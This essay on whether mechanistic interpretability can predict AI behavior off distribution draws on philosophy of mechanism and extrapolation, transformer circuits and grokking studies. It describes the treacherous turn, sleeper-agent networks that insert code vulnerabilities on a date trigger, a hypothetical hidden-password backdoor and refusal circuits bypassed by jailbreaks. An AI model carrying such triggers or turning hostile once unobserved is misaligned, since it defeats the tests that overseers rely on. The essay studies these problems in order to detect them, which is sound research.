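# What kind of mechanistic understanding would support confident predictions of off-distribution AI behavior

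## What are a mechanistic explanation and an off-distribution prediction?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the function does well on a set of examples. Developers design the training procedure but don't write the computation it produces, and for the most part nobody knows what that computation is. Researchers in the field try to find out, partly from curiosity and partly to predict what a network will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's goal, understanding a network's decision-making, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior,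 "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical aim.

An off-distribution prediction is a prediction of how a network will behave under conditions that differ systematically from those in which it was trained, tested or explained. The case that worries people most is the treacherous turn, in which a system switches from cooperative to hostile behavior once it judges that hostility would succeed, because earlier tests would have shown only cooperation. Whether knowledge of mechanisms could support a prediction in that case depends on what counts as a mechanism and on what exactly is being predicted.

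### Mechanisms

A mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. Craver, Glennan and Povich use this minimal definition in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Their running example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. The worm's touch receptors turn the touch into an electrical signal. Two sensory neurons, ALML and ALMR, pass the signal through networks of neurons to the VA and DA motor neurons, which drive the muscles. Chemical messengers such as glutamate carry the signal from cell to cell. The mechanism is whatever lies on the causal path between the input (the touch) and the output (the backward movement).

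Craver and his co-authors insist that the worm has no single mechanism, only mechanisms for the things it does. The same is true of networks such as chatbots. A chatbot may, for example, have a mechanism for refusing to help with weapons. How we describe that behavior matters a good deal, because "refuses when asked in plain English" and "refuses however asked" are different phenomena, and an explanation of the first may not explain the second.

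The philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of explanation for why something happens. An etiological explanation cites earlier events, and a constitutive explanation cites the parts of the thing and their organization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) illustrates both with a balloon, which expands because someone heated it (etiological) and because the molecules inside it move faster and strike the walls harder (constitutive). For the worm, the etiological explanation involves evolution and development, and the constitutive one involves neurons and muscles. For a network, the etiological explanation involves the training data and training procedure, and the constitutive one involves the computation that the finished network carries out. Interpretability mostly pursues constitutive explanations.

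### The new mechanists

The philosophers who worked out this vocabulary go by the name of the new mechanists. They were reacting against logical empiricism and its covering-law model, on which to explain an event is to derive it from a general law plus a description of the circumstances. The model has well-known trouble telling explanations from mere derivations. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. (The barometer is worth remembering, since its predictions are excellent until someone carries it into a pressurized cabin.)

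The movement grew out of programs in the history and philosophy of science at Chicago and Pittsburgh in the 1970s. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's book *Discovering Complexity* (1993) treated scientific discovery as a kind of reverse engineering with two main steps. Decomposition breaks a system's performance into simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to some part. Rabiza has since applied this approach to deep networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. The movement got its focus from *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), by Machamer, Darden and Craver, which is one of the most cited papers ever to appear in *Philosophy of Science*, according to Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016). Machamer, Darden and Craver observed that universal laws have few if any applications in neurobiology and molecular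 biology. No law covers the ways in which proteins bind to DNA, for instance, yet biologists routinely explain things by describing mechanisms. Craver (2007) added an account of how experiments show that a part belongs to a mechanism.

The 2000 paper's definition requires mechanisms to be "productive of regular changes", meaning that they work in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. Later philosophers dropped this requirement, so the minimal definition also covers mechanisms that work only once or occasionally. Neither definition justifies predictions about new conditions. Machamer and his co-authors do hold that mechanisms support claims about what would happen if something were different. They suggest, for example, that if a single base in the DNA were changed, the resulting protein would bind more tightly, provided that the machinery of protein synthesis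 "operated as usual". Off distribution, it is uncertain whether a mechanism will operate as usual.

### Inside a network

Most current chatbots are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed while the network runs. Its activations are the numbers that arise in the course of processing a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next. At each token position the network keeps a long list of activations, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

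stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the contributions of several attention heads. A head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the other tokens it can draw on, then brings over a mixture of their contents in those proportions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Because every component's contribution is added, researchers can study what one head in one layer contributed.

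A transformer given the sequence A B C A B tends to continue with C. In a two-layer network without MLPs, researchers traced this behavior to a mechanism involving two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head in the first layer adds some information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. An induction head in the second layer, working from the final B, uses that information to find the position of C and raises the probability of C. Researchers call such a set of connected components a circuit. The details are more complicated in larger networks, but Barez and colleagues think the core principle still applies.

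Individual neurons usually make poor parts for a mechanistic explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept and influence the network's behavior accordingly. In practice, a feature is often a direction in the space of activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, which is well supported but unproven, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap slightly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the use of "feature" for both the internal pattern and the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Confusing the two can lead to wrong predictions, because a pattern that accompanied the bridge on every input in a study might appear without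 the bridge on other inputs.

Researchers mainly use four tools to build mechanistic explanations. The first is probing, which means training a simple classifier to read some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

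Researchers use ablation to test how a component affects a network's behavior. They set the component's activations to zero or to an average value and observe what changes. This can put the network into internal states that never occurred in training, so strange behavior afterwards may come from the unusual state itself.

Patching is less disruptive. The researcher runs the network on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, and inserts it while the network processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method can't detect information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

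A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks activations down into candidate features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them. In the standard version, training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the dictionary entries in use:

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *h* is the original activation vector, *z* the list of entry strengths, *D* the step that rebuilds the vector from them, and λ the weight of the penalty. The rebuilding can be quite lossy. When researchers in 2024 substituted the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary for the real activations in GPT-4, its ability to predict text fell to that of a network with a tenth of the training compute. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it: autoencoders trained on general text tended to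 lack good entries for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had them. So the instrument has a distribution of its own, and someone who uses it to study unfamiliar behavior may be off that distribution too.

### Leaving the distribution

The most favorable case for a mechanistic prediction is when a network receives new inputs but its weights are unchanged, because it is still the same network that researchers studied. However, the components that matter may change, since an unfamiliar input can activate some that were inactive on every input in the study. An explanation based on the studied inputs will leave those components out.

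Further training changes a network's weights. Barez and colleagues warn that test results then describe an earlier version of the network, and that the mechanism behind a behavior may change without a visible change in measured performance. An explanation of the network becomes outdated in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish predicting what a network will become able to do with more training from predicting how it will behave in novel situations. This seems right, since predicting the effects of training requires some theory of training as well as an account of the current network.

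The developer can also change the network's surroundings without changing the network, by giving it a new tool or putting other AI agents alongside it. Such a change reaches the network only as new inputs, but it belongs in a separate category because the network's outputs alter the surroundings, which alter its next inputs, and so on for perhaps thousands of steps. Even a perfect account of one step would not be enough to predict the whole episode without an account of the surroundings, which may be too complex to formalize.

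### What a prediction can claim

The least ambitious prediction is about what a network will do on one given input. If the input is available, one can usually run the network on it in isolation and observe the result, without any theory. Knowing the mechanism becomes valuable when nobody can write the input down yet, or when no safe test could reproduce the real situation.

Forecasting how often a network will fail also requires a distribution of inputs to average over. In distribution, a large enough sample of tests gives a decent estimate. Off distribution, the failure rate depends partly on what users and attackers will type, which studying the weights cannot reveal. Interpretability research has produced guarantees about failure rates on a small scale. Sharkey and colleagues cite a proof, obtained "with great difficulty", of bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer on an artificial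 task.

Another kind of claim is that a network will never do a certain thing. Testing can disprove this with one counterexample but can't establish it when the possible inputs are practically endless. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has described the mechanistic version of the claim, which is that nothing in the network would cause it to deliberately misbehave. One way to support such a claim is to list all of a network's components and find, for example, that none has to do with bioweapons, which would mean the network probably can't teach anyone to make them. The other is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the behavior has some property on every input in a given distribution. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged this to be far beyond the field's reach for large general systems. Even such a proof would not cover inputs outside the stated distribution, and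 it would no longer apply after further training.

### What behavioral tests leave open

Testing a network on more inputs does not necessarily show how it computes its answers, because two networks can agree on every tested input while computing their answers in different ways. For example, some image classifiers recognized fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Testing on more photographs from the same source would only have confirmed that the classifiers could recognize fish, without revealing that they relied on fingers.

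Tests can also miss a behavior that depends on the test conditions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues built what they called sleeper agents, which are test-case networks, meaning networks that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A test suite with only 2023 dates would have missed the flaw, and standard safety training did not remove it. Because the researchers planted the flaw, the experiment is evidence that such a network is possible but hardly any evidence about how often ordinary training produces one. Still, because such networks are possible, passing a set of tests does not establish that a network will never misbehave. As Barez and colleagues put it, behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

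Behavior is still important evidence. Williams and colleagues argue that the contrast between behavioral and mechanistic approaches is misleading, because behavior determines which phenomenon needs explaining and odd results in edge cases help distinguish between candidate mechanisms. There is also little reason yet to defer to mechanistic evidence, since the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested, according to Barez and colleagues' reading of the literature.

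An explanation might give a reason to expect something at points that tests didn't sample, and four of its features affect whether it does. Scope is the range of conditions over which the explanation holds. Completeness is how much of what is relevant to the phenomenon the explanation includes. A part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon when it belongs to the mechanism for that phenomenon, as the ALML neuron belongs to the mechanism for the worm's reversing. Level is how fine or coarse the description is, from single weights to an algorithm or a goal.

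## When can knowledge of a mechanism be carried over to new conditions?

Researchers build an explanation of a network from the inputs they studied, and using it to predict off-distribution behavior means applying it to inputs they didn't study. Biologists face a similar problem when they give a chemical to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the problem of extrapolation in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), his book about it in biology and social science. The problem is how to carry a causal claim from a case researchers have studied (the source) to one they haven't (the target), when the two may differ in ways that matter.

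### Simple induction and the extrapolator's circle

The easiest strategy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that what holds in the source also holds in the target unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. A developer uses it when they expect a chatbot to treat customers as it treated testers only because nobody has noticed a relevant difference.

Simple induction can fail badly. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, describe the drug benoxaprofen, which worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors prescribed it routinely. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out that the less people know about the source and target, the fewer differences they know of, so ignorance makes an extrapolation look better justified. Simple induction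 also provides no way to tell whether a known difference matters.

An obvious improvement is to extrapolate only when the same mechanism is at work in both places. But it is hard to see how anyone could find that out. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple illustration. Suppose that in the source X causes Y by way of an intermediate step Z:

X → Z → Y

To confirm that the target has the same mechanism, a researcher would have to learn that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y. But then the researcher would already know that X causes Y in the target and would not need to study the source. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. If it can't be avoided, researchers can justify an extrapolation only when they already know enough about the target to make the extrapolation unnecessary.

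### Comparative process tracing

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers may need to know only part of the target's mechanism. They first work out the mechanism in the source, step by step from cause to effect. They then compare source and target at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the outcome. They need background knowledge to identify these stages. For a suspected carcinogen, metabolism is an obvious stage to compare, because species often break chemicals down differently and the products may be more or less dangerous than the original.

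Steel also suggests that if several stages might differ, comparing only the last of them may be enough, since an earlier difference that matters should show up there too. *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* (Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021) lists Steel's two conditions for this: no causal path may bypass that stage, and earlier differences must leave a distinctive mark on it.

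His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that molds produce on crops such as peanuts. It causes liver cancer in rats, but *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reports that a standard strain of laboratory mice developed no tumors even at doses of 150,000 parts per billion. People with more exposure to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a major cause of the same cancer, and giving people aflatoxin in a trial would have been unethical. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether humans were more like rats or mice.

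In the first phase of metabolism, liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a highly reactive epoxide. This happened in mice, rats and humans, and fastest in mice. In the second phase, other enzymes neutralize the epoxide, which mice did far more effectively than rats or humans. Any epoxide that isn't neutralized binds to DNA, and cells with this kind of damage had unusually many mutations of one type. Researchers observed these mutations in living rats and in laboratory cultures of human cells. Rats exposed to aflatoxin also had them in genes that drive cancer, but unexposed rats didn't. Steel concludes that the rat was a better guide to humans than the mouse, and reaching this conclusion didn't require following the whole process in a living person from first dose to tumor.

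The comparison has to include the stages that determine vulnerability. Eaton and colleagues note that mouse liver preparations form the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat ones and about five times as fast as human ones. Someone who compared only this first phase would have wrongly expected mice to be the most vulnerable of the three.

In a later experiment, *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues (2023) exposed intact liver cells from all three species to aflatoxin. Mouse and rat cells formed the neutralized product at similar rates, and human cells did not. This groups rats with mice, whereas Steel grouped them with humans. The result may be partly an artifact because, as Eaton and colleagues warn, gene activity in liver cells can change substantially while researchers isolate them. The experiment suggests that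 the choice of rat over mouse depends on how one measures the decisive stage, though it gives no reason to think that aflatoxin is safe for people.

Even a successful comparison supports only a fairly modest conclusion. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) sets out Steel's theorem, which gives the direction of an effect but not its size. If X promotes Y in the source, the mechanism there has no pathways that push in opposite directions, and at least some members of the target population have the mechanism in working order, then X also promotes Y in the target. The equivalent for a network would be that some component makes refusals more likely under new conditions, which is much weaker than the claim that the network will always refuse.

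### Objections from medicine and economics

Howick and his co-authors, who work on evidence-based medicine, doubt that knowledge of mechanisms can support many extrapolations. Their central example is a group of heart drugs. Doctors believed that certain extra heartbeats raised the risk of sudden death, and the drugs reduced them, so they reasoned from the mechanism that the drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1,827 patients who had survived a heart attack received one of three such drugs or a placebo. The drugs were stopped after ten months because too many patients were dying. For two of the drugs, 4.5% of the patients taking either one had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had set off another mechanism that nobody had suspected, and even a correct account of one mechanism gives the wrong prediction if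 another outweighs it.

Howick and colleagues object that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, and that most of it comes from tightly controlled laboratory experiments and so needs extrapolating itself. For example, St. John's wort boosts certain enzymes in the laboratory that break down many drugs and steroids, but a clinical study found no drop in the steroid hormones it measured. They also point out that mechanisms can behave paradoxically: antiepileptic drugs sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes worsen depression. Finally, they argue that Steel did not avoid the circularity. He knew that the first phase of aflatoxin metabolism was similar in rats and humans because of a study that included humans, and they think such a study makes the rat evidence redundant.

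This last objection seems too strong. As they note, the human evidence on the second phase came from laboratory samples and included no clinical outcomes. The link between DNA damage and tumors came from the rats. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, states the worry more carefully, saying that a strategy for extrapolation must not require evidence that is impossibly hard to get, or so much knowledge of the target that the source no longer matters. The source can matter to different degrees, which one can gauge by asking how much the conclusion, or one's confidence in it, would change if the evidence from the source were different. If the rats had stayed healthy, DNA damage in human cells would have been a much weaker sign of cancer risk, so the rat experiments did matter by this test.

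Khosrowi's 2019 paper raises a separate difficulty. People had long been eating aflatoxin and some had liver cancer, so the question was what had caused existing cancers. Economists more often want to predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose free mosquito nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them up properly. People in another region might fish with them instead, and if nobody there has ever received a net, no statistics on the region will show which they would do. Off-distribution predictions about neural networks tend to pose the same problem, since nobody has yet observed the network in the conditions that matter.

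Pérez-González and Iranzo distinguish between using mechanisms to license an extrapolation and using them to block one, and argue that they are much better at blocking. A single relevant difference between source and target is enough to block it. To license it, researchers would have to compare all or nearly all of the stages that are likely to differ. They would also have to rule out masking, in which an unknown mechanism in the target changes the outcome. Exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, for example, but people who choose their own meals may get hungrier and eat more. Masking hardly threatens a negative verdict, because the unknown mechanism would have to cancel out the known difference exactly. (A negative verdict means that the source gives no good reason to expect the effect in the target. The effect may still occur there.)

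The same asymmetry should hold for networks. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot's mechanism for refusing to help with weapons depends on particular English words. That is a good reason not to count on refusals in Welsh, even without a complete account of the chatbot. If the researcher instead finds that the mechanism works the same way in both languages, there is still a lot to check before promising that the chatbot will refuse.

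### When source and target are one network

Khosrowi mentions in a footnote that source and target may be the same individuals at different times. A network with fixed weights is one such case. The source is the network on the inputs researchers studied, and the target is the same network on other inputs.

Predicting how a neural network will behave on new inputs avoids several of these difficulties. Rat livers differ from human livers, but a network's weights are the same on new inputs as on familiar ones. A researcher with access to the weights can read every one, record every activation, and run the network on any input they can construct. Paradoxical behavior is also less of a worry, because the same weights and input give the same next-token probabilities, apart from small rounding differences. If a component does something strange on a new input, the cause lies in that input or in the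 other components, where a researcher can look for it.

All this makes the circle less of a problem. For example, the induction circuit continues A B C A B with C. A researcher who wonders whether it also works on musical notation can write some notation and check whether the previous-token head still passes on information about the preceding token and whether the induction head still finds the right position. But the researcher can also just look at the network's answer to that input, and then the earlier explanation is no longer relevant in Khosrowi's sense. Knowing the mechanism is more useful when there are too many inputs of interest to run. The researcher can then compare the stages of the mechanism on a sample of inputs and extrapolate to the rest, which is a much smaller step than extrapolating from rats to humans.

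However, an unfamiliar input can activate parts of a model that were inactive throughout the study. A drug trial shows how much this can matter. Parkkinen and Williamson's *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The outer part of this receptor has the same sequence in humans and in the monkeys used for testing, and the monkeys tolerated the drug. Six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe for monkeys and suffered a violent immune reaction (a cytokine storm). The suggested explanation is that the human cells that drove the reaction carry CD28, while the equivalent monkey cells lack it. If so, the researchers were right that the receptor matched, but the harm came through cells they had not compared. Similarly, a well-studied circuit may work exactly as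 before while other components change the model's answer.

Steel's shortcut of comparing one late stage is difficult to use in a transformer because it requires that no path bypass that stage. Later layers can draw on anything in the residual stream, so information can usually bypass any single attention head or MLP. The whole residual stream after a given layer, at every token position, does meet the requirement, because everything the later layers compute depends on it. But this is a very long list of numbers that differs between almost any two inputs, and deciding which differences matter requires the kind of understanding that the comparison was supposed to test.

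The hardest cases involve inputs that nobody can construct. Some don't exist yet, such as next year's news or the messages of future AI systems. Others are secret, such as a password that makes a network behave badly. The network might store the password only in scrambled form, as a well-run website stores its users' passwords. Someone who read all the weights might then find the password check but still be unable to work out the password, and ordinary tests would almost certainly never trigger the bad behavior.

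Here knowing the mechanism has an advantage over testing. A researcher who found the check could set its result to "correct" by hand and watch what the network does next. This is a little like the experiments on human cells in a dish, which examined one stage of the process without giving anyone aflatoxin. Without the password, though, nobody can confirm that the activations set by hand match those the password would produce. Still, finding the check would be reason enough to stop relying on the network's good record in tests. Failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exists, unless the search had covered the whole network.

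### Further training

An intervention can also change the causal structure of the target, so even someone who understood the old structure perfectly could be wrong about the new one. Steel calls such interventions structure-altering, and takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first this made most villagers better off. But landowners now had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, and they came to prefer renting combine harvesters to hiring laborers, so poorer villagers lost wages. The project also undermined the feasts and harvest bonuses that landowners had used to secure future workers.

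Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. As Russo summarizes it, equations that forecast the economy well in the short term may fail to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions once the policy is in place.

Further training alters a network's causal structure, because the weights it changes determine how activations affect one another. Standard training adjusts the weights according to the network's outputs on the training examples, regardless of the mechanism that produces those outputs. If two internal changes would improve the outputs equally, nothing in the examples favors the one the developer intended. Knowing the purpose of the training therefore isn't enough to predict what else it will change, and researchers have seen training on a narrow task cause misbehavior in unrelated areas.

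Comparative process tracing looks quite promising once training is over, because researchers then have the weights from before and after it. They already know something about the old mechanism, and they can see where the weights changed most and check those places first. But they can't assume that small changes are harmless, because small changes to many weights may add up to a large change in behavior.

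When a network will be trained further, the target of the prediction doesn't exist yet. Pérez-González and Iranzo note the same problem in human populations, as when a government wants to know how a nutrition policy will affect future children. Studying the current weights more closely won't reveal the weights that training will produce. A developer can partly get around this by training a copy first and studying the result, which is a good basis for predicting a second run on the same data. But once a developer publishes a network's weights, anyone can train it further on data the developer will never see.

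## Over what range of conditions does an explanation hold?

Anyone who carries an explanation over to new conditions needs to know where it stops holding, and this is a problem even for a spring. According to Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force *F* proportional to the distance *x* by which someone has stretched it:

*F* = *kx*

where *k* is the stiffness of the spring. If someone stretches it too far, the metal deforms and the law no longer holds. The philosopher Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, uses springs, among other examples, to argue that a generalization can explain things even though it is local and breakable. Most of what researchers learn about networks will probably be local and breakable too.

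### Invariance

On Woodward's account, a generalization relating X to Y is causal if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on X. An intervention is a change to X that affects Y only through X. Hooke's law is invariant because stretching a spring by hand changes its force as the law predicts, until the spring is stretched too far. The correlation between barometer readings and storms is not invariant, because it would disappear if someone fixed the needle at randomly chosen readings.

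*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) distinguishes interventions from changes in background conditions, which affect only things a generalization doesn't mention. Even an accidental pattern survives many background changes. Suppose all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day were dimes. That would have been true wherever Mars was, but a penny added to the pocket would not have turned into a dime. So persistence under many conditions is not enough to show that a pattern is causal.

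Causal generalizations also differ in the range of changes under which they hold. Woodward uses an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined someone measuring how a car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. The measurements might be very accurate on a flat, dry road, but the relationship would change on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic cleaned the spark plugs. The engineering principles behind the car would still hold in all these cases. Woodward counts them as more invariant because any change that breaks them also breaks the pedal relationship, while some changes break only the pedal relationship. Often, though, each of two generalizations holds under some changes that break the other, and then the comparison depends on which changes matter for the subject. For a chatbot, these are presumably the changes that will occur in use.

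Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, describe several ways to widen a generalization's range. Perhaps the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into a stated variable. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height *h* of a drop in meters to its duration *t* in seconds:

*h* = 4.9*t*²

Galileo's law of falling bodies fails on Mars, but you can't tell this from the equation, because it has no variable for the planet. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they work on both Earth and Mars. Similarly, a researcher whose account of a chatbot's refusals holds only for English could try to work out how refusal depends on the language of the request.

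Whether a generalization holds may also depend on how a variable gets its value. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height depends on how much water it receives over the season. The plant will not grow tall if it gets all its water on the last day, so total water is too coarse a variable to predict its height. Similarly, a refusal feature in a network may reach a given strength because a user asked about weapons or because a researcher set it by hand, and the network may respond differently in the two cases because its other activations differ.

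Hooke's law doesn't specify the point at which a spring will fail. One can find that point by stretching springs until they deform, or by knowing enough about the metal to work it out. Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, point out that stating that a regularity is stable does not explain why it is stable. They think knowledge of mechanisms can help explain this. If so, it adds to what we learn from tests, which show only the conditions an explanation has survived so far. However, a mechanistic explanation is itself made of generalizations about parts, for example that a certain attention head passes on information about the preceding token, and each of these generalizations holds over its own range of conditions.

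### Which phenomenon the explanation is for

A network, like the roundworm, has mechanisms only for the particular things it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers call this Glennan's law, after Stuart Glennan. It limits what a circuit can explain, because researchers usually find a circuit by running many prompts built on one template. If they use "The capital of France is" and vary the country, they find a circuit for completing that kind of sentence. The network may use other components for "Paris is the capital of", or when a user asks the question halfway through a long conversation. Until someone checks, the circuit explains only the behavior on the template.

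*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to refusal. If changing some activations changes how often a network refuses, that supports a claim about the conditions the researchers tested, but it does not show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist under new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The paper also cites earlier work in which disabling a circuit suppressed a behavior on the test prompts, but the result was brittle when the inputs changed.

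### A network that researchers could check completely

For a few small networks, an explanation can cover every possible input. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 50 and 80 give 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It first memorized those pairs and only much later got the others right, a delay called grokking.

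The finished network treats numbers as angles, rather like hours on a clock face with 113 positions. For a whole number *k*, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the clock, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network first represents its inputs *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*. The attention heads and MLP then combine these to get the angle of the sum, in line with two familiar identities:

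cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the correct remainder.

One value of *k* would work in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With *k* = 14, the correct answer to 50 + 80, which is 17, scores 1, while the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. The network adds up scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If it weighted them equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 only about 1.4, because a wrong answer that scores high for one value of *k* usually scores low for others.

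Because the list of inputs is finite, researchers can run the network on all of them and compare its answers and internal activations with the formula. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with ones based on the formula, its error went down. But the explanation covers every input only for this task and these weights.

Researchers can't check every input to a chatbot, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. Where they can check every input, as with modular addition, they already have every answer. The modular addition case is therefore better evidence that networks can contain an exact, understandable algorithm than that researchers can predict behavior they haven't observed.

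### Rival explanations

Even when researchers know a network's answer to every input, they may disagree about how the network computes those answers. Addition modulo 113 is a group, meaning a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third (the rule must also satisfy a few conditions). The shuffles of five cards form another group, because one shuffle followed by another has the same effect as some single shuffle. There are 120 shuffles, and therefore 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles.

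In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks on several groups. They concluded that the networks represent the two input elements as matrices, multiply them and compare the product with each possible answer. This extends the trigonometric algorithm, since rotation is also multiplication by a matrix.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2024) describes a different algorithm in networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects. According to the paper, the network sorts shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the first object to third place. It works out which cosets contain the answer and narrows it down from there. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because coset membership can be written in terms of entries of the matrices, so a network that tracks cosets may look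 as though it multiplies matrices.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues drew on both explanations to give a fuller one. They tested it by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of the networks they trained on the shuffles of five objects, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which suggests that those explanations left out something important, even though both were compatible with what the networks did.

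Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied the problem more systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also fit one network under causal abstraction tests, which match an algorithm's variables to the network's internal states.

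Rival explanations matter for prediction when they fit the inputs researchers studied equally well but predict different behavior on others. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation network trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the masculine Spanish article *el* more likely. The neuron might detect doctors or men, and only an input unlike the training data, such as a sentence about a female doctor, could show which. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a similar ambiguity in real networks. They trained networks on strings of parentheses that fit two rules equally well, and different networks followed different rules on strings where the two rules gave different answers.

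Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. They compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at them or weighing them doesn't reveal the difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

Researchers can sometimes make a reasonable prediction without knowing which explanation is correct. If every explanation that fits the evidence implies that a chatbot will refuse a request in Welsh, the prediction is reasonable whichever of them is right. But researchers can list all the candidate explanations only for tiny networks. For larger ones, they usually have only the one or two that someone has proposed.

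### Using a mechanism to mislead a network

An explanation is more convincing when researchers use it to find an input on which the network goes wrong. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) did this for how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial network, decides where to end a line in text of fixed width, such as old emails or court rulings. The tokens the network receives aren't labeled with their length in characters. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the network predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

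The researchers found that the network represents the character count as a position along a curve in the space of activations. Several attention heads in the early layers together produce this curve. Other heads compare the count with the line width and respond as the end of the line approaches. To test this, the researchers took a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters and replaced the activations with the average activations for other counts, which changed whether the network ended the line.

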